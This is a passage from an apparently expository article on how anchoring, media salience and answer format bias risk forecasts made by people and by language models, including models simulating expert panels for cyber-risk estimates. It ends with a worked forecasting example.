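Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with an ordinary single-prompt forecast using the same evidence, and LEAP did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration across several models, but those measures do not isolate anchoring. LEAP's design should keep a number in one article from affecting how the model reads another. However, every call includes the question, so a threshold in the question, such as an index level of 6,050, could pull every judgment in the same direction.

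If the threshold shifts the judgments in the same direction, the formula would also understate the forecast's uncertainty, because it assumes that their errors are independent and reduces the uncertainty with each one. With nine articles and a starting estimate that all have a standard deviation of 20, the basic formula gives the forecast a standard deviation of 20/√10, or about 6.3. If the threshold had raised all nine judgments by 10, the forecast would be 9 too high, which is more than its standard deviation. Running LEAP on the same evidence with a high threshold, a low one and none at all would show whether this happens.

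## Eliciting risk and policy forecasts from models

Governments and companies often want the probability of something that has rarely or never happened. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated risks such as a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put that risk at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

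Historical data can't settle the probability of a rare event. If no epidemic of a certain kind has occurred in 50 years, its annual probability could be anything from almost zero to about 6 percent, since even at 6 percent there is a 4.5 percent chance of going 50 years without one. Future events won't soon show which estimate was right either, because something with an annual probability of 1.5 percent happens about once in 67 years. A misleading number can do a lot of harm when the prior estimate is this uncertain.

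Newspapers also tend to cover such risks heavily, and surveys and public figures publish estimates of them that end up in training text. A model may therefore be anchored to those estimates before anyone writes a prompt.

### Vivid causes of death

The best-known evidence that publicity distorts estimates of risk comes from research on people. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. The estimates below are geometric means, and the last column gives the number of deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975.

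| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate after 50,000 | Estimate after 1,000 | Deaths in newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 12 |

The participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, as tends to happen when uncertain estimates move toward a typical value. Even their estimates for homicide were too low. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern. Estimates for homicides, floods and tornadoes were above the curve, while those for asthma, diabetes and stroke were below it. The newspaper's coverage was similarly skewed. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicides were more common.

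The experiment also shows anchoring. The group given the larger number produced higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its typical estimate was about twice as high, although the two numbers differed by a factor of 50, which gives a logarithmic anchoring index of about 0.19. Even a true, relevant fact in the instructions can therefore shift a whole set of risk estimates.

Explaining these biases to people did not help. In a later experiment, 29 students saw 19 pairs of causes of death with an earlier group's mistaken answers, and read an explanation of how memorable events and media coverage can mislead people. On average, 53.8 percent of their answers were closer to the truth than the earlier group's, compared with 52.4 percent for students who did not read the explanation.

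Publicity may matter less than this study suggests. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed that study's data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three. But people overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones only in the 1978 data, and the combined evidence favoured no difference by a factor of about five to seven. Deaths people could recall among their acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

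A language model could be more biased than people, because it has no acquaintances to correct what it reads, or less biased, because its training text contains mortality tables as well as news. Few studies test this directly. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases in models, includes a group of availability and salience biases and cites the research on memorable hazards, but a general availability score would not show whether a model overestimates deaths from tornadoes. Lu and Zhang's experiment is closer to a direct test, since even balanced articles about an event slightly raised forecasts of it, but it concerns what a system finds in a search rather than what a model learned in training.

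A better test would be to ask models to estimate deaths from many causes in places whose statistics they are unlikely to have memorised. If media coverage biases the models, their estimates should be higher for heavily reported causes than for rarely reported ones that kill as many people.

### Percentages and odds

The answer format can greatly affect estimates of very small probabilities. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside a long forecasting tournament on existential risk. Respondents first gave percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

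| Median estimate for 2100 | Percentage | Odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. Anchoring on the examples may explain this, but the follow-up also changed the answer format. To express a 1 in 15 million chance as a percentage, someone would have to write 0.0000067 percent, and many people probably treat 1 percent as the smallest sensible answer. Neither result is clearly unbiased, because percentages may raise people's answers and examples of remote chances may lower them. Testing both formats with and without the examples would separate the two effects.

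The comparison covered only the public. The tournament's superforecasters and experts, who gave median forecasts of 0.38 percent and 3 percent for extinction caused by AI, might have been more consistent because they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for language models, though it would be inexpensive to run. There is some reason to expect an effect, because models strongly tend to give multiples of five when they rate their confidence, and the smallest one above zero is 5 percent. Jhang's unusual scales do not test this, because a scale from 0 to 13 makes tiny probabilities no easier to write.

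### A risk with famous estimates

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' answers can be compared with the researchers' answers.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
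|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Part of this gap exists because Kauk averaged five runs for each model. A rough calculation from the study's reliability figures suggests that the models' single answers would still vary only about a quarter as much as the researchers'.

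About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training that shapes models' behaviour. The models do not simply repeat the 2023 survey, since neither its median nor its mean is 10 percent. A bias toward round numbers could also contribute to the cluster. Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without the published estimates still give similar answers.

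More reasoning barely changed the estimates. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, and more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for a typical model among the cheapest to 13 percent among the most expensive. More capable models may understand the risk better, but price is a crude measure of capability, and the study has no true value to compare the answers with. It also used only one English prompt and asked for a probability between 0 and 1, so it can't show how much the answers depend on wording or format.

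Even if ten models all answer about 10 percent, that is weak confirmation, because their errors may be highly correlated.

### Structured panels of experts

Organisations that need numbers for rare risks often use expert panels with fixed rules. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, recommend such rules because context can bias expert judgment. These are four common methods:

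- In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts privately give estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds.
- IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. As Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps, experts investigate alone and give a private estimate, see the group's results, discuss them with a facilitator, and then give a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates.
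- In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator guides a group that shares information and works toward a consensus, as Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes.
- In Cooke's method, experts also answer questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know. Experts who do well on these get more weight in the final result.

Cooke's weights depend on an expert's calibration and on how narrow the expert's ranges are. Suppose an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of 20 test questions. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. An expert with six true values below the range and six above it would get almost no weight.

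The private first estimate protects against anchoring on other panellists, because experts give it before seeing anyone else's, but they can still anchor on a number in the briefing, which everyone reads. The private second estimate reduces social pressure, but by then the experts have seen the group's numbers and may anchor on them. Cooke's weighting does not prevent anchoring, but it can reduce the influence of experts who anchor strongly, provided the test questions contain similar anchors and the resulting errors affect their scores.

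Getting private first estimates from a language model only requires separate conversations. But copies of one model have the same training and usually the same briefing, so they can share an anchor even if none is shown the others' answers. Cooke's weights would also make little difference, because the copies would probably get similar scores. The weights make more sense for a panel of different models, as long as they have not memorised the answers to the test questions.

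### Models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace some of the experts with models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this at the organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine types of cyberattack, each with this basic structure:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

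For one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they compared a human panel with a simulated one. The human panel was nine cybersecurity experts who followed the IDEA protocol. In the simulated panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five roles, such as different kinds of security specialist, and gave a single round of estimates. Both panels saw baseline values for attacks without AI and estimated how those values would change if attackers had AI systems of increasing ability.

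The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If a model's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half the experts' figures, its estimate of total damage is an eighth of theirs. In the study, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

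Anchoring on the baseline would produce this pattern, but so would justified caution. A cleaner test would keep the baseline fixed and add an irrelevant number, such as the count of attackers in an unrelated scenario. Changing the baseline would not separate the two explanations, because even unbiased estimates should rise if attacks are already more common. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes four checks on the simulated experts, including whether their estimates follow task difficulty and respond sensibly to stronger attackers or defences, but none of them tests for anchoring.

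Murray and colleagues report two other weaknesses. Estimates from the five roles varied less than those from the human experts, and the estimated risk was sometimes lower for a more capable AI system, even though the prompt described that system as able to do everything the weaker one could. One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the model's estimates for implausible values. This can catch absurd numbers, but a reviewer who sees the model's estimate before making their own may anchor on it.

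Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran fuller simulations, with five roles, a model as mediator and two rounds. Fritz was also one of the researchers on the SaferAI study. They repeated its ransomware questions with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. These are the final medians for the most capable hypothetical AI system:

| Quantity | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
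| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Low estimates are therefore not typical of all models. On average across the ransomware questions, first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models hardly changed. Asking one model to play five experts adds little diversity, most of which disappears in the second round.

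The models' agreement with humans on other questions was mixed. In an earlier study of malware development, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. For ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

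Lorenz and Fritz also tested the simulated panels on quantities with known values, because agreement with experts does not prove accuracy. The panels estimated an AI agent's success rate on one of three cybersecurity benchmarks after seeing the other agents' results. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The panellists' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases.

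The ransomware questions also produced an accidental test of anchoring. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The panel had to estimate the average ransom, but the wording did not make clear whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts left them out and started near $550,000. Four of the five roles on each model included them and started near $165,000, which is 30 percent of $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every role started within 6 percent of $550,000. The low estimates therefore came mainly from a misreading, but they show that one ambiguous line in a briefing can shift most of a simulated panel in the same way.

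The second round made the Claude panel's estimates worse. The one role that had interpreted the question as the human experts did had estimated $575,000. After receiving a summary that gave the panel's mean as $254,000, it changed its estimate to $275,000, and its response described the earlier figure as an outlier. By the formula used earlier for market prices, this change implies a weight of about 0.93 on the panel's mean. The corresponding role on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate, and its response suggested that the others had confused the size of the ransom with the probability of payment. A single case can't show how often this happens, but discussion can clearly spread anchored errors as well as correct them.

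*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes interest in using language models to simulate experts, since few real experts know both AI and a risk such as cyberattacks. But it cites research by Selby and colleagues in which models' estimates were biased toward well-represented contexts and inconsistent between models. It also warns of circularity when models estimate risks from systems like themselves, and suggests combining their estimates with human oversight. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even where it forecasts as well.

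### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many ransomware attacks will force a hospital in its country to turn away ambulances next year. An analyst could use a model as follows. The figures are invented, and the note after each step gives its status as a remedy for anchoring or salience bias, or as a way to detect either.

1. The analyst removes other people's forecasts and unnecessary numbers from the briefing, then asks the question in 20 new conversations. The median answer is 14. (Tested on models: experiments with and without anchors show that leaving one out avoids its pull. This can't remove numbers learned in training.)
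2. Hospital records show 45 such attacks in the past five years, or nine a year. The analyst adds this base rate and asks again in new conversations. The median falls to 11. (Tested on models: prompts to use base rates brought only a small gain, which was not statistically significant.)
3. The analyst asks for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles instead of a single number, and gets 4, 10 and 24. Since models' ranges are usually too narrow, the analyst widens this one according to the model's past errors. (Tested only on people: drawing a histogram reduced anchoring in the hotel experiment. Jhang's test of five weighted estimates in models is related, but found no clear benefit.)
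4. The analyst repeats the third step with the number 3 or 40 in the prompt. When the prompt says the number is random, the medians are 10 and 11, a logarithmic index of 0.04. When it attributes the number to an official memo, they are 7 and 16, an index of 0.32. The analyst discards these answers but rechecks every official figure in the briefing. (Tested on models as a way to measure anchoring, but untested as a way to improve forecasts.)
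5. The analyst replaces the names of the country and a notorious criminal group with neutral labels. The median falls from 10 to 8. Because the labels may also have hidden useful facts, the analyst adds those facts to the masked version and tries again. (Untested as a remedy for salience.)
6. Only now does the analyst look at a crowd forecast, which is 8. On past questions of this kind, the best weight for the model was one third, so the combined forecast is 10/3 + 2 × 8/3, or about 8.7. The analyst calculates this instead of asking the model to revise its answer. (Tested on models for probabilities: a simple average did better than GPT-4's and Claude 2's own revisions.)

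Masking names can make estimates much less accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and of one benchmark, Cybench, the correlation between estimated and true success rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The correlation turned negative partly because leaving out a strong agent lowers the average of the others, so a panel that guesses near that average gives strong agents slightly lower estimates. Still, most of the panels' accuracy came from knowing which agents they were judging.

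The procedure is untested. A researcher could compare it with a single prompt on several hundred resolved questions, and remove one step at a time to see which ones help. Much of it could not be used for a question like the human-caused epidemic, because there may be no useful base rate and there are too few similar events to set a weight for the crowd. The analyst could still keep published estimates out of the first prompt, rerun it with different anchors, and ask for the answer both as a percentage and as 1-in-X odds. If the two answers differed widely, the analyst should report both, because there would be no track record to show which format was better.
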